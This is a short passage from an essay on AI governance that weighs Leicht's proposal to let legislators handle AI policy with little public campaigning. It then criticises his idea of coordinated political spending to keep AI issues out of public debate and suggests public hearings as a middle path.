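Leicht says the objection "keeps me up, too". He replies that voters elect representatives to work on hard problems and can judge the results afterward. He would give policymakers until at least the next presidential election to produce something, with as little campaigning on the issue as possible. Legislatures handle many technical subjects this way, and few people think voters should choose the details of aircraft safety tests.

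But replacing a senator may not let voters undo a mistake with superintelligence. Leicht also goes further than leaving legislators alone, suggesting that companies and safety groups coordinate their political spending to keep politicians from bringing some AI issues into public debate. That would let the people with the most money decide what voters hear about, and voters couldn't judge politicians' records on the issues left out. Publishing drafts and holding public hearings that include workers and communities would answer some of the objection without making every technical choice a campaign issue.
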